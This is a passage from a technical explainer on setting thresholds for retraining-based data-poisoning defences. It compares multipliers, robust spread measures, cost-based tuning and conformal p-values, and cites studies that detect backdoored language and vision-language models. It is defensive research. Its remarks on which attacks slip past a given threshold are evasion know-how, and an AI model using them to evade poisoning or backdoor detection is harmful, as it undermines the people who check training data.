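At k = 1, the false-positive rate is 16% or 17%, so the IBM rule should remove one or two of the ten honest devices in a typical run. If the devices' scores are independent, the rule will keep all ten in only about one run in six. Removing one or two honest devices is much better than removing the five that a threshold of zero could remove, but it still discards 100 or 200 of 1,000 clean readings.

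The harm from discarding devices depends on what they measure. If they all measure similar things, the remaining eight or nine can probably supply enough data for the model. In the air-quality example, though, a discarded sensor may be the only one near a particular factory.

A defender can keep more honest devices by raising k or by retesting before rejecting a device. In one of EPA's plans for testing wells, a well counts as contaminated only if its first measurement and a repeat measurement are both above the limit. For 12 wells, 20 background measurements and one chemical tested once a year, this plan uses a k of 1.47, which gives about a 10% chance of a false alarm in at least one well. Without the repeat measurement, k would have to be about 2.6 to keep the chance of a false alarm the same.

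A defender with 12 segments could do something similar by rerunning the test, with new random seeds and a new quiz sample, on any segment that exceeds the threshold. This adds little compute because most segments pass the first time. However, a clean segment that really is unusual will probably fail both tests.

### Three standard deviations on real mail

Nelson's experiments provide a check on the assumption of normality. He ran his defence on 1,000 messages that included no attack emails, and repeated this 100 times with different training inboxes and calibration sets. On average, the rule rejected 2.8% of the legitimate messages and 3.1% of the spam.

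If clean scores were normal and the calibration exact, each of the two tests would reject 0.13% of clean messages, and together they would reject at most 0.27%. The actual rates were more than ten times that maximum. If scores were normal, a multiplier of only about 2 would make two tests reject about 3% of clean messages.

Estimation error probably explains little of the gap. With Nelson's 50 clean trials, the t distribution gives a false-positive rate of about 0.23% per test, or less than 0.5% for the two tests combined. EPA's tolerance factor for 99% of scores with 50 trials is 2.862, so a multiplier of 3 should have kept each test's false-positive rate below 1% in at least 95% of calibrations. Using the median makes the estimate slightly less precise, but not enough to matter here.

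A more likely cause is that the clean scores had a long tail on the harmful side. Most emails barely change a spam filter, but a few long ones with unusual vocabulary may change it a lot, especially when the training set has only 100 messages. This skew can be enough by itself. In an exponential distribution, which peaks at its lowest value and has a long tail above it, 1.8% of scores are more than three standard deviations above the mean, and 2.5% are more than three standard deviations above the median, which Nelson's rule uses instead.

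EPA found the same problem when it simulated a million sets of skewed background data for each combination of settings and calculated limits as if the data were normal. The false-positive rates were higher than intended, often by a lot, and the excess was greatest for the strictest limits. With a single retest, the rates tended to fall below the intended level. Taking logarithms can often make skewed pollution data closer to normal, but this doesn't work for harm scores because many are negative.

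Discrete scores may also have contributed. Nelson averaged each message's effect over three quiz sets, so his scores moved in steps of a third of a message. Suppose 44 of the 50 calibration messages change nothing, and each of the other six causes one extra mistake on one of the three quiz sets. The median is then 0 and three standard deviations are 0.328, just below the score of 0.333 for a single mistake. The rule therefore rejects every message that causes a mistake, which is about 12% of clean mail. If seven calibration messages had caused a mistake instead of six, three standard deviations would be 0.351, and the rule would reject none of these messages.

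Long tails and discrete scores are both inferred explanations, and the rejection rates can't show how much each contributed. Either way, a defender shouldn't read k = 3 as a false-positive rate of 0.13%. It is safer to run the finished rule on clean candidates not used for calibration and count how many it flags, as Nelson did.

Nelson trained one filter on all 1,000 messages and another on only those that passed the test. The second filter caught 87% of spam, compared with 80% for the first, but it correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail, compared with 97% or 98% (the dissertation gives both figures). Some of the rejected messages evidently made the filter worse at catching spam, but they still count as false positives because nobody planted them.

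### Mean or median

Nelson's use of the median only partly protects the threshold against a stray result in the clean trials. Suppose the highest score in the worked example is 8.0 instead of 2.0, perhaps because someone mislabelled a batch of trusted data. The mean rises from −0.5 to −0.2, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.09. For k = 3, the threshold moves from 2.5 to 6.1, and a segment that reduces the model's performance by 6 points now passes.

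The median is still −0.5, but the threshold three standard deviations above it is 5.8. Replacing only the mean barely improves it, because most of the distortion comes from the standard deviation, where squaring gives extreme scores a large weight.

The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is a measure of spread that extreme scores barely affect. The defender calculates how far each clean score is from the median, ignoring the sign, and takes the median of those distances. In a normal distribution, half of all values are within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745 makes it comparable with s. In the worked example, the MAD is 0.5, which converts to 0.74. A threshold set three times that distance above the median is 1.7, whether the highest score is 2.0 or 8.0.

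When scores are normal, this protection makes the threshold vary more from one calibration to the next. A MAD from 20 trials is then only about as precise as a standard deviation from seven, and a median from 20 trials is about as precise as a mean from 13.

The MAD also works badly with coarse scores. In the worked example, it gives a spread of 0.74, while the standard deviation is 1, largely because half of the scores are exactly one step from the median. If more than half of the clean trials have the same score, the MAD is zero and the rule flags every score above the median. This would happen with the 50 calibration messages described above, because 44 of them changed nothing. A defender who uses the MAD therefore needs finer scores, for instance from a loss.

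Using the median can cause false alarms when clean scores have a long tail on the harmful side, because the median is then below the mean, which lowers the threshold. In the example with six harmful calibration messages, using the mean would have raised the threshold from 0.328 to 0.368, and the rule would have passed every message that caused just one mistake.

Whether the standard deviation or the MAD is the better choice depends on why a clean score is extreme. The defender can often find out, because the candidate behind the score comes from the trusted set. If the data is mislabelled or poisoned, the defender should remove it from the trusted set and rerun any trials that used it. If it is genuine, other honest sources may score just as high, and the threshold should allow for them. The standard deviation partly allows for such scores, whereas the MAD mostly ignores them.

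## Choosing the multiplier: precision, recall and tuning on a validation set

Clean trials alone can't show which k is best, because that depends on the poison and on how much each kind of mistake costs.

### Recall falls, precision usually rises

Raising k can lower recall but never raise it, because any candidate above the higher threshold was already above the lower one. Precision usually improves, because clean candidates score lower on average and drop out of the flagged group faster than poisoned ones.

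Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations. Recall is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds k − 2.5. With k = 1, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the average poisoned score, so the rule catches 93% of the poison. It catches 69% with k = 2 and 31% with k = 3.

Precision also depends on how many candidates are clean. If 2 of 12 candidate segments are poisoned, k = 1 flags an average of 1.87 poisoned segments and 1.59 clean ones, so precision is about 54%. The table compares 12 candidates with 1,000, with two poisoned in each case.

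| k | Recall | Clean flagged, of 10 | Precision, 2 poisoned in 12 | Clean flagged, of 998 | Precision, 2 poisoned in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 1.6 | 54% | 158 | 1% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.2 | 86% | 23 | 6% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.01 | 98% | 1.3 | 31% |

Raising the multiplier k can lower precision if some clean data is more harmful than the poison. Suppose an attacker limits every poisoned segment to about two standard deviations of harm, while one clean segment in a hundred scores above four. Raising k from 1 to 3 means the detector misses all the poison but still flags the clean outliers, so precision drops to zero.

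Raising the threshold also gains little when most clean scores are already far below it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for finding poisoned tasks in fine-tuned language models, uses a default threshold of a 60% attack success rate. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% reduced the number of poisoned Llama models it correctly identified from 65 to 30, out of 108, but hardly changed the number of false alarms. In one set of 30 clean models, the same model exceeded every threshold. In another set of 48, one to three models exceeded the threshold, depending on where it was set.

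### Base rates

The base rate is the share of candidates that are poisoned, and it explains why precision is so much lower with 1,000 candidates than with 12. The odds that a flagged candidate is poisoned are

(poisoned candidates / clean candidates) × (recall / false-positive rate)

With k = 2, recall is about 30 times the false-positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is poisoned by about 30. If 2 of 12 segments are poisoned, a flag raises the odds from 2:10 to about 6:1. If 2 of 1,000 emails are poisoned, it raises them only to about 1:16.

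Raising k can make up for a low base rate, but it greatly reduces recall. With 2 poisoned emails in 1,000, the defender needs a k of about 3.4 to get precision above 50%. Recall is then 18%, and the rule misses both poisoned emails about two times in three.

Retesting flagged candidates, as in EPA's plan for wells, works better if most of the variation comes from retraining noise. With k = 2, the first test flags about 24 of the 1,000 emails. If the defender discards only those that exceed the threshold again, recall is 48% and precision is 65%, assuming the two results are independent. A single test with k = 3 has 31% recall and 31% precision.

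Many published evaluations use a far higher proportion of poisoned cases than a defender is likely to meet. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Each test used 24 backdoored models and 24 clean ones. In one test, the paper's own detector flagged all 24 backdoored models and 2 clean ones, a precision of 92%. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, the same error rates would give a precision of 11%.

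Often there is no attack. Every flagged candidate is then clean, so precision is zero for any k, and all that matters is how useful the discarded data was.

### What each mistake costs the final model

Precision weights all false alarms equally, but the defender cares about the model trained on the remaining data. Baracaldo and colleagues ran experiments in 2017 with a threshold of zero, varying the number of examples per device and the share of compromised devices. They compared their filter with calibrated RONI, with no defence, and with a model trained only on the honest devices' data. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

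| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Segment filter, threshold of zero | Calibrated RONI | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.44 | 80.18 | 73.47 | 87.32 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.14 | 75.36 | 50.58 | 90.47 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 | 93.06 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 | 92.98 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.82 | 87.99 | 90.09 | 92.87 |
| 70 | 20% | 67.56 | 79.18 | 72.76 | 92.97 |

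With 10 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the poison lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the filter recovered 12 of them. With 50 examples per device, the same share of compromised devices lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the filter's mistakes reduced accuracy more than removing poison improved it. The filtered model scored 83.43%, compared with 85.79% without a defence.

Baracaldo and colleagues blamed false positives with a very large negative effect, and advised choosing the segment size carefully. But the loss of clean data is probably not the whole explanation. When 70% of the devices were compromised and each contributed 50 examples, a model trained only on data from the honest 30% still reached 91.36%. So the filter could have discarded most of the honest data without much harm to the model, as long as it also removed the poison.

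More likely, it sometimes discarded honest devices and kept a compromised one. With ten devices, one of them compromised, discarding five honest devices raises the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 20%. Between those two levels in the table, accuracy with no defence fell from 86% to 62%. Clean data is also more valuable when it is scarce. With 10 examples per device, training on the honest 30% gave only 76.90% accuracy.

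With 50 or 70 examples per device, calibrated RONI did better than the zero-threshold filter when 10% of devices were compromised and worse when 20% were. This is consistent with the effect of base rates, since a rule that flags data more readily is more useful when poison is common. However, RONI also tests examples one at a time, so the threshold isn't the only difference between the two methods.

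Other experiments suggest that losing a little clean data barely reduces accuracy. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained small neural networks on seven datasets of 100 to 300 training examples. Their defence ranks examples by how unlikely their labels are under the model, then cuts where that measure changes most steeply. Such a rule removes some examples even from clean data. With no attack, it discarded about 2% of the examples, and accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on average across the seven datasets. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the defence raised accuracy by about 3.6 points. On these figures, using the defence raises expected accuracy if the chance of such an attack is above about one in thirteen.

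This doesn't hold for every defence. *SoK* (2025), a review that reran many backdoor defences under common conditions, found that many lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs even without an attack.

### A cost rule for k

A defender who can put rough numbers on the two mistakes can calculate a starting value for k. The expected cost of a threshold is

poisoned candidates × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + clean candidates × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

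In the earlier example, 2 of the 12 segments are poisoned. If each poisoned segment left in the data lowers accuracy by 5 points and each clean segment discarded lowers it by 1 point, the expected loss is 10 points with no filtering, 5.1 with k = 0, 2.3 with k = 1, 3.3 with k = 2 and 6.9 with k = 3.

At the best threshold, a small change in k adds as much to one cost as it takes from the other. This happens where the height of the poisoned curve divided by the height of the clean curve equals

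(clean candidates × cost of a false alarm) / (poisoned candidates × cost of a miss)

If both curves are normal with the same spread, and the poisoned curve is δ standard deviations higher, the ratio of their heights at k is e^(δk − δ²/2). Setting the two ratios equal and solving for k gives

k = δ/2 + (1/δ) × ln[(clean candidates × cost of a false alarm) / (poisoned candidates × cost of a miss)]

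In the example, the fraction is 10/10, so its logarithm is zero and the best k is 1.25, with an expected loss of 2.1 points. With 2 poisoned candidates among 1,000 and the same loss for each type of error, the fraction is about 100 and the best k is 3.1. If a miss adds 20 points of loss instead of 5, the best k for 12 segments falls to 0.7.

The defender rarely knows how many candidates are poisoned, but the logarithm keeps the effect of a bad guess on k fairly small. With δ = 2.5, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten changes k by about 0.9.

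The weaker assumption is that the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed poison add up separately. In the IBM results, discarding an honest device seems to have done very little harm when the poison was gone and a lot when it remained. The number of false alarms a defender can tolerate therefore depends on how many poisoned segments the rule misses. A simulation can represent this, but a formula that assigns a fixed harm to each error can't.

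### Tuning k on labelled candidates

Baracaldo and colleagues suggested in their 2018 paper that a defender could tune the threshold on a cross-validation set, but gave no results for this. Unlike calibration, tuning needs examples of poison. A defender might have some from an earlier attack. Otherwise, the defender has to apply a known attack to clean data. A procedure could look like this:

1. Split the trusted data into three parts before making any candidates. If the data comes from several sources, keep each source within one part.
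2. Run clean trials on the first part and calculate m and s.
3. Make clean candidates and poisoned candidates from the second part, and measure their harm scores.
4. For each k from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.25, count how many candidates of each kind score above m + k·s.
5. Choose k by one of the criteria below.
6. Measure the false-positive rate and recall of the finished rule on the third part.

For step 3, the defender can use one of the attacks from the IBM experiments. This attack takes a legitimate example, changes its label and moves its features towards the other class. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how aggressive the attack is, so the defender can produce poison of several strengths.

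The clean trials used to compute m and s can't also be used to choose k, because none of n scores can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above their mean. For ten trials the limit is 2.85, so a rule with k = 3 would never flag any of them, however badly it performed on new clean data.

Even a threshold chosen on hundreds of clean scores may produce false alarms on new ones. *Localize-and-Detect* set a threshold strict enough to give no false alarms on 430 clean task evaluations, and caught 77 of 108 poisoned models with it. The same threshold flagged 4 of 432 evaluations of other clean models, although the tasks were also selected differently there.

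If there is too little trusted data for three parts, the defender can use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five groups, fit m and s on four, count the flags in the fifth, and repeat until each group has been left out once. The count covers all the data, but no candidate is tested against a threshold fitted using that candidate.

A defender with plenty of trusted data may not need the untrusted data. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about backdoored language models. Most existing detectors need known clean models to set their parameters, but a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. If the 2017 IBM experiments used ten devices, the 91.36% model learned from 150 honest examples. One of the group's later experiments on the same kind of data had 300 trusted examples, so training on those alone would have been a strong alternative.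 For harder tasks, the trusted set is usually too small to train a good model but may be large enough for tuning.

### F1, a capped false-positive rate or final accuracy

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the share of poison in the validation set because it includes precision. In the running example, where poison is 2.5 standard deviations more harmful than clean data, the k that maximizes F1 is about 1.2 if half the candidates are poisoned, 1.7 if 2 of 12 are, and 3.1 if 2 of 1,000 are. A defender who tunes k on an even mix and then tests 1,000 emails, two of them poisoned, will discard about 115 clean ones.

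Some validation sets contain even more poison. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a method that chooses its threshold by maximising F1. The paper's configuration set has 160 clean models and 864 backdoored ones. With those proportions, a detector that flagged every model would have an F1 of 0.92. A defender can avoid this problem by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on the validation set, then using them to calculate precision at a realistic base rate.

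Another criterion is the highest recall at a capped false-positive rate. The defender decides how much clean data they are willing to lose, such as 5%, and picks the lowest k that keeps the false-positive rate under that cap. The resulting k doesn't depend on the share of poison in the validation set.

The last criterion is the accuracy of the final model. For each k, the defender filters a simulated batch, trains a model on the remaining data and tests it on trusted examples that were not used in the filtering. This accounts for any remaining poison becoming more concentrated as clean data is removed. If the defender scores all twelve segments before deleting any, k only determines how many of the highest-scoring segments are deleted, so each simulated batch requires at most 13 different models, however many values of k are tested. Some of the batches should contain no poison, so that the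 result includes any accuracy lost to filtering when nobody is attacking.

All three criteria are noisy on small validation sets. With 20 poisoned candidates, an estimated recall of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to distinguish neighbouring values of k. Picking a value from the middle of a range that performs about equally well is safer than picking the value with the single best result. Guo and colleagues report a wide range like this for their detector, whose accuracy stayed high for thresholds on either side of the chosen one.

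### Tuned on one attack, tested on another

The main objection to tuning is that it fits k to the simulated attack, and the real one may be quite different. Suppose the defender simulates a crude attack whose poisoned segments score 5 standard deviations above clean ones. With 2 poisoned segments among 12 and the costs used earlier, the cost rule gives a best k of 2.5, which catches 99% of the simulated poison. If the real poison scores only 2.5 standard deviations above clean data, the same k catches 50% of it, and the expected loss is 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the best k for the real attack.

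Tuning on an attack that is too weak does less harm. With k = 1.25, the rule catches almost every segment from the stronger attack. But it also discards about one in ten unpoisoned segments instead of fewer than one in a hundred, and the expected loss is 1.1 points instead of 0.1. A defender who is unsure how strong the attack will be should therefore simulate the weakest attack that would still do unacceptable damage.

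Some published results come from tuning and testing on the same attack. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) designed four defences against one attack, which places its poisoned examples in a tight cluster. Two of the defences flag examples whose distance from their neighbours, or from the centre of a class, is below a threshold. Gulciftci and Gursoy tried a range of thresholds and compared the defences at their most accurate settings. These two defences reached perfect precision and recall on two image datasets. Results like these show that a good threshold exists, but a defender without labelled poison would still have to find it. Gulciftci and Gursoy left tests against other attacks to future work.

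Guo and colleagues did test across attacks. They set thresholds for six detectors on models with one backdoor, BadNet, whose trigger is a simple patch in the image. They then tested the detectors, with those thresholds, on six different backdoors in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These are the results for LLaVA-NeXT, the model family they had used to set the thresholds. Each number is out of 24.

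| Detector | BadNet | VL-Trojan | Color | VLOOD | BadToken | MTAttack | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 24 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 21 | 5 |
| NC | 22 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| BYE | 23 | 24 | 9 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 4 |
| TCAP | 23 | 22 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| ToT | 24 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| HalluProbe | 24 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 1 |

Every detector caught at least 22 of the 24 models with BadNet, the backdoor used for tuning. On other backdoors, all except HalluProbe, Guo and colleagues' own detector, caught 12 or fewer at least once.

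A lower threshold would not fix every missed detection. STRIP flagged 4 of the 24 models with the VLOOD backdoor and 5 of the 24 clean ones, so its score contains little or no sign of that attack, and a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms. NC flagged 13 of the VLOOD models and only 2 of the clean ones, so a lower threshold might have caught more. Unlike these detectors, the retraining test examines data rather than finished models, but it can miss attacks for the same two reasons. No value of k will detect a focused attack that leaves performance on the quiz set unchanged, but a lower k may be enough to detect a mild general attack.

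Thresholds can also fail to carry over between datasets. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports that the fixed thresholds of three older detectors were no longer best when the dataset or model design changed, so they had to be reset for each combination in the comparison. *SoK* recommends tuning and validating defences on several datasets for this reason.

### Reducing the dependence on the simulated attack

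When a validation set includes several simulated attacks, average recall can hide an attack that the filter almost entirely misses. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for poisoned image-text pairs on data that mixes several attacks. In an equal mixture of two, the filter caught 100% of the poison from the first attack and 4.67% from the second, an average of about 52%. In mixtures of four attacks, it caught more of the poison from the second attack than from the first. Overall recall was 70% in one four-attack mixture and 86% in another, largely because the latter mixture contained less poison from the attack that the filter detected badly.

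It makes more sense to judge each k by its worst result. The defender calculates the expected loss for every simulated attack at each k, then picks the k with the smallest worst-case loss. This usually means tuning for the weakest attack in the collection. The defender has to leave out attacks that the retraining test can't detect at any threshold. Otherwise, the defender may lower k and discard clean data to catch poison that scores no higher than the clean data.

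Capping the false-positive rate avoids this objection when choosing k. Recall falls as k rises for every attack, so the lowest k that meets the cap gives the highest recall against all of them. The defender can find this k without simulated poison. With 2 poisoned segments among 12 and a 5% cap, k is 1.64 if the clean distribution is known. The rule then discards at least one honest device in about two of every five runs, and catches 80% of the poison if it is 2.5 standard deviations more harmful than clean data.

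*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a method for detecting backdoor triggers in prompts to language models. The method sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from about 100 harmless prompts. In four tests, its false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 5% and 8%, and it caught at least 99% of the prompts with triggers.

However, the cap holds only for clean data that resembles the data used to set it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set a threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models, and that threshold flagged every backdoored model in the study. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above it. All the earlier clean models came from one training recipe, so the measured false-positive rate didn't cover this case.

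A cap also does not show whether the rule catches enough poison to be worth running, so simulated attacks are still useful after the defender has chosen k. If recall against a plausible attack is too low, the defender can average more runs, use a larger quiz set or change the size of the base training data, and then recalibrate. In the running example, halving the standard deviation of the scores would place the poison 5 standard deviations above clean data and raise recall at k = 1.64 from 80% to more than 99.9%. Choosing these settings by their results on simulated poison brings back some of the risk of fitting the rule to one attack, so the final check should use an attack that was not used to choose them.

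## Using a p-value instead of a fixed multiplier

A p-value is the probability that a clean candidate would score at least as high as the one under test. In their 2018 paper, Baracaldo and colleagues suggested that a defender who can model the distribution of clean scores could test the hypothesis that a segment is legitimate, then set the threshold from the model and a chosen p-value.

There appears to be no published test of p-value thresholds on harm scores from retraining. The case for such thresholds rests on statistical theory and on experiments with other kinds of score.

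### The null hypothesis

A test needs a precise null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the candidate's harm score comes from the same distribution as the scores of clean trials measured in the same way. This differs slightly from assuming that the segment is legitimate. A focused attack that leaves the quiz results unchanged produces ordinary scores, so the null hypothesis holds even though the data is poisoned. A legitimate sensor beside a busy road may produce a very small p-value because none of the trusted sensors is in a similar place.

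A p-value is also not the probability that the candidate is clean, which depends on what fraction of the candidates are poisoned. In the earlier example, poison scores 2.5 standard deviations above clean data. If the defender flags every candidate with a p-value of 0.05 or less, about 76% of the flagged candidates are poisoned when the pool has 2 poisoned candidates out of 12, but only about 3% when it has 2 out of 1,000.

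The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the test controls. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which looks for poisoned image-text pairs, reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that a new pair is poisoned, and its reference set contains pairs that are probably poisoned. The test therefore limits the share of poisoned pairs it accepts, rather than the share of clean pairs it discards. A defender who has kept examples from an earlier attack could do the same with harm scores, but the limit would apply only to poison that resembles those examples.

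### Fitting a curve

The parametric version fits an assumed distribution to the clean trials and takes the p-value from its tail. The 20 clean trials in the worked example had a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If a suspect segment scores 2.5, three standard deviations above the mean, a normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.0013.

That p-value is too small, because the mean and standard deviation are only estimates. The t-based prediction formula allows for this and gives 0.0043.

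With 20 trials, flagging every candidate whose t-based p-value is 0.05 or less is the same rule as setting k to 1.77. The p-value makes it easier to choose k, especially when the defender has many candidates to test, but it doesn't make the assumed shape of the distribution more accurate.

A small parametric p-value can mean that the candidate is unusual or that the fitted curve is wrong. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) distinguishes between testing whether data follows a specified distribution and testing whether it looks like a reference sample. A defender wants to know whether the candidate looks like clean data, and can test that without fitting a curve.

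### Ranking the candidate among the clean scores

The rank version compares the candidate directly with the n clean trials:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The suspect in the worked example scored 2.5, higher than all 20 clean scores, so its p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is eleven times the p-value from the t distribution. A suspect that scored 1.0 would have a p-value of 3/21, or 0.14, because two clean scores are at least that high.

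The rank version relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores would not change their joint probability. This holds if the suspect is clean and the defender has measured it in the same way as the 20 clean trials. Each of the 21 scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the suspect has a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first, a 2 in 21 chance of ranking in the top two, and so on. The chance that a clean suspect's p-value is at or below any cutoff is therefore never higher than the cutoff, whatever the shape of the clean distribution.

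The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself. Without it, any suspect that beat all the clean trials would have a p-value of zero.

Ties make the test more cautious, because a clean score equal to the suspect's counts against flagging it. Counting ties this way also makes the test less erratic. In the earlier example with 50 calibration messages, a threshold three standard deviations above the median rejected every message that caused one mistake if six calibration messages had also caused one, but none of them if seven had. The rank p-value of such a message only rises from 7/51 (0.14) to 8/51 (0.16).

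Statisticians call these conformal p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies them as a way to test whether new data points come from the same distribution as a clean reference set. The scores can come from any method, including a black-box model. For a retraining test, the score is d and each reference point is a whole clean candidate, such as one segment. *ConfHit* (2026) adds the condition that the process producing the scoring function must not depend on the reference data.

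Exchangeability is a strict form of the earlier advice to match the clean trials to the real test. Scoring clean trials on 200 readings and suspects on 300 violates it, and so does deleting segments between the clean trials and the real test. A clean segment that mixes readings from several sensors also isn't exchangeable with a segment from a single sensor.

### The error rate of a single calibration

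Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over all the clean samples a defender might have drawn. With 20 trials and a cutoff of 0.05, the rule flags any suspect that scores above the highest clean trial. If all 20 trials fall in the lower 90% of the clean distribution, the rule will flag more than 10% of clean candidates. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, so about one defender in eight will have a false-positive rate more than double the intended 5%.

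If scores don't tie, the false-positive rate of a single calibration follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of trials and ℓ is cutoff × (n + 1), rounded down. The standard deviation of this rate, relative to its mean, is roughly 1/√(n × cutoff). For a cutoff of 0.05, that is about 45% with 100 trials and 14% with 1,000.

Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of defenders, such as 90%, instead of only on average. With 1,000 clean trials, their main adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With 20 trials, the smallest possible p-value under their formula is about 0.21, so even the most harmful segment would pass at any normal cutoff. A defender with so few trials can only get a guarantee that holds on average.

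### How many trials a small p-value takes

With n clean trials, a rank p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). For 20 trials the minimum is 0.048, whether the suspect lowers accuracy by 3 points or 30. This is just low enough to test one suspect at the 5% level, but not several. Suppose a defender tests ten honest segments against 20 clean trials and flags any segment that scores higher than all 20. If all 30 scores are exchangeable, the highest is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 10/30, or one in three.

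A Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 12 segments, the defender flags only p-values up to 0.05/12, or 1/240. The correction works however the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. But it greatly increases the number of clean trials needed:

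| Candidates tested | Highest p-value flagged | Minimum clean trials | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 239 | 478 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 19,999 | 39,998 |

Lanyon and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a small language model took ten minutes a run. At that rate, 239 trials take more than three days and 19,999 take about nine months. For segments, the supply of trusted data is a tighter limit than time. If each segment has 100 readings, 239 separate clean segments need 23,900 trusted readings, and a defender who has that many has little need for another 1,200 from untrusted devices.

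With the minimum number of trials, a suspect also has to do more harm than every clean segment to be flagged. If even one clean segment does more harm, the poison goes undetected, so a defender should run more trials than the minimum.

The parametric version has no such limit, which is its main attraction. In the worked example, the suspect's t-based p-value of 0.0043 narrowly misses the cutoff for 12 segments, and a slightly higher score would pass with the same 20 trials. But 20 trials give almost no information about events that happen once in 240 times, so the small p-value comes from the assumed curve, which is least reliable in the far tail.

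### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni is strict because it tries to avoid even one false alarm. A defender who tests many candidates may accept a few, as long as most of what the rule discards is poisoned. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works towards this goal in three steps:

1. Choose a level q, such as 10%, and sort the m p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare each p-value with q × rank / m.
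3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below this number, then flag that candidate and every candidate ranked before it.

Suppose a defender tests eight segments against 199 clean trials, so p-values move in steps of 0.005, and sets q to 10%.

| Rank | P-value | 0.10 × rank / 8 | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.0375 | Yes |
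| 4 | 0.085 | 0.0500 | No |
| 5 | 0.310 | 0.0625 | No |
| 6 | 0.450 | 0.0750 | No |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.0875 | No |
| 8 | 0.940 | 0.1000 | No |

Rank 3 is the last rank with a p-value within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three segments, including the one at rank 2, whose p-value is above its limit. Bonferroni at 10% would flag only the first segment, and an uncorrected cutoff of 0.10 would flag four.

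The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. This rate is the expected share of flagged candidates that are clean, where the share counts as zero if the rule flags nothing. When the rule flags something, the share is one minus the precision. If none of the data is poisoned, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging anything, and that chance is also at most q.

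The false discovery rate is an average over many batches, so the share of false alarms in any one batch can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on that share for a single batch of outlier tests. These limits hold at all cutoffs at once, so a defender can look at the results before choosing a cutoff.

The procedure also needs fewer clean trials when more of the candidates are poisoned. If r poisoned candidates all beat every clean trial, each has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), and the procedure flags them if n + 1 is at least m/(q × r). At a q of 5%, two poisoned segments among 12 need 119 trials, compared with 239 for Bonferroni. For 1,000 emails, the defender needs 399 trials if 50 are poisoned and 9,999 if only two are.

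All the p-values depend on the same clean trials, so they tend to rise and fall together. If the clean trials score unusually low, every suspect tends to get a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two clean suspects' p-values is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.045 with 20 trials, and prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate. Their proof holds however the outliers behave, but it requires the clean suspects to be independent of each other and of the reference data.

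Other methods do fail when the p-values share a reference set. One is Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues found that a Fisher test with an intended error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time when the reference set is large and there are three times as many test points as reference points. A defender could avoid the dependence by running separate clean trials for each suspect, but this wastes most of the computation. With 12 suspects and 240 trials, separate groups of 20 give a minimum p-value of 1/21, while sharing all 240 gives 1/241. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) also proposes one shared reference sample instead of separate ones.

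### Trials that reuse data

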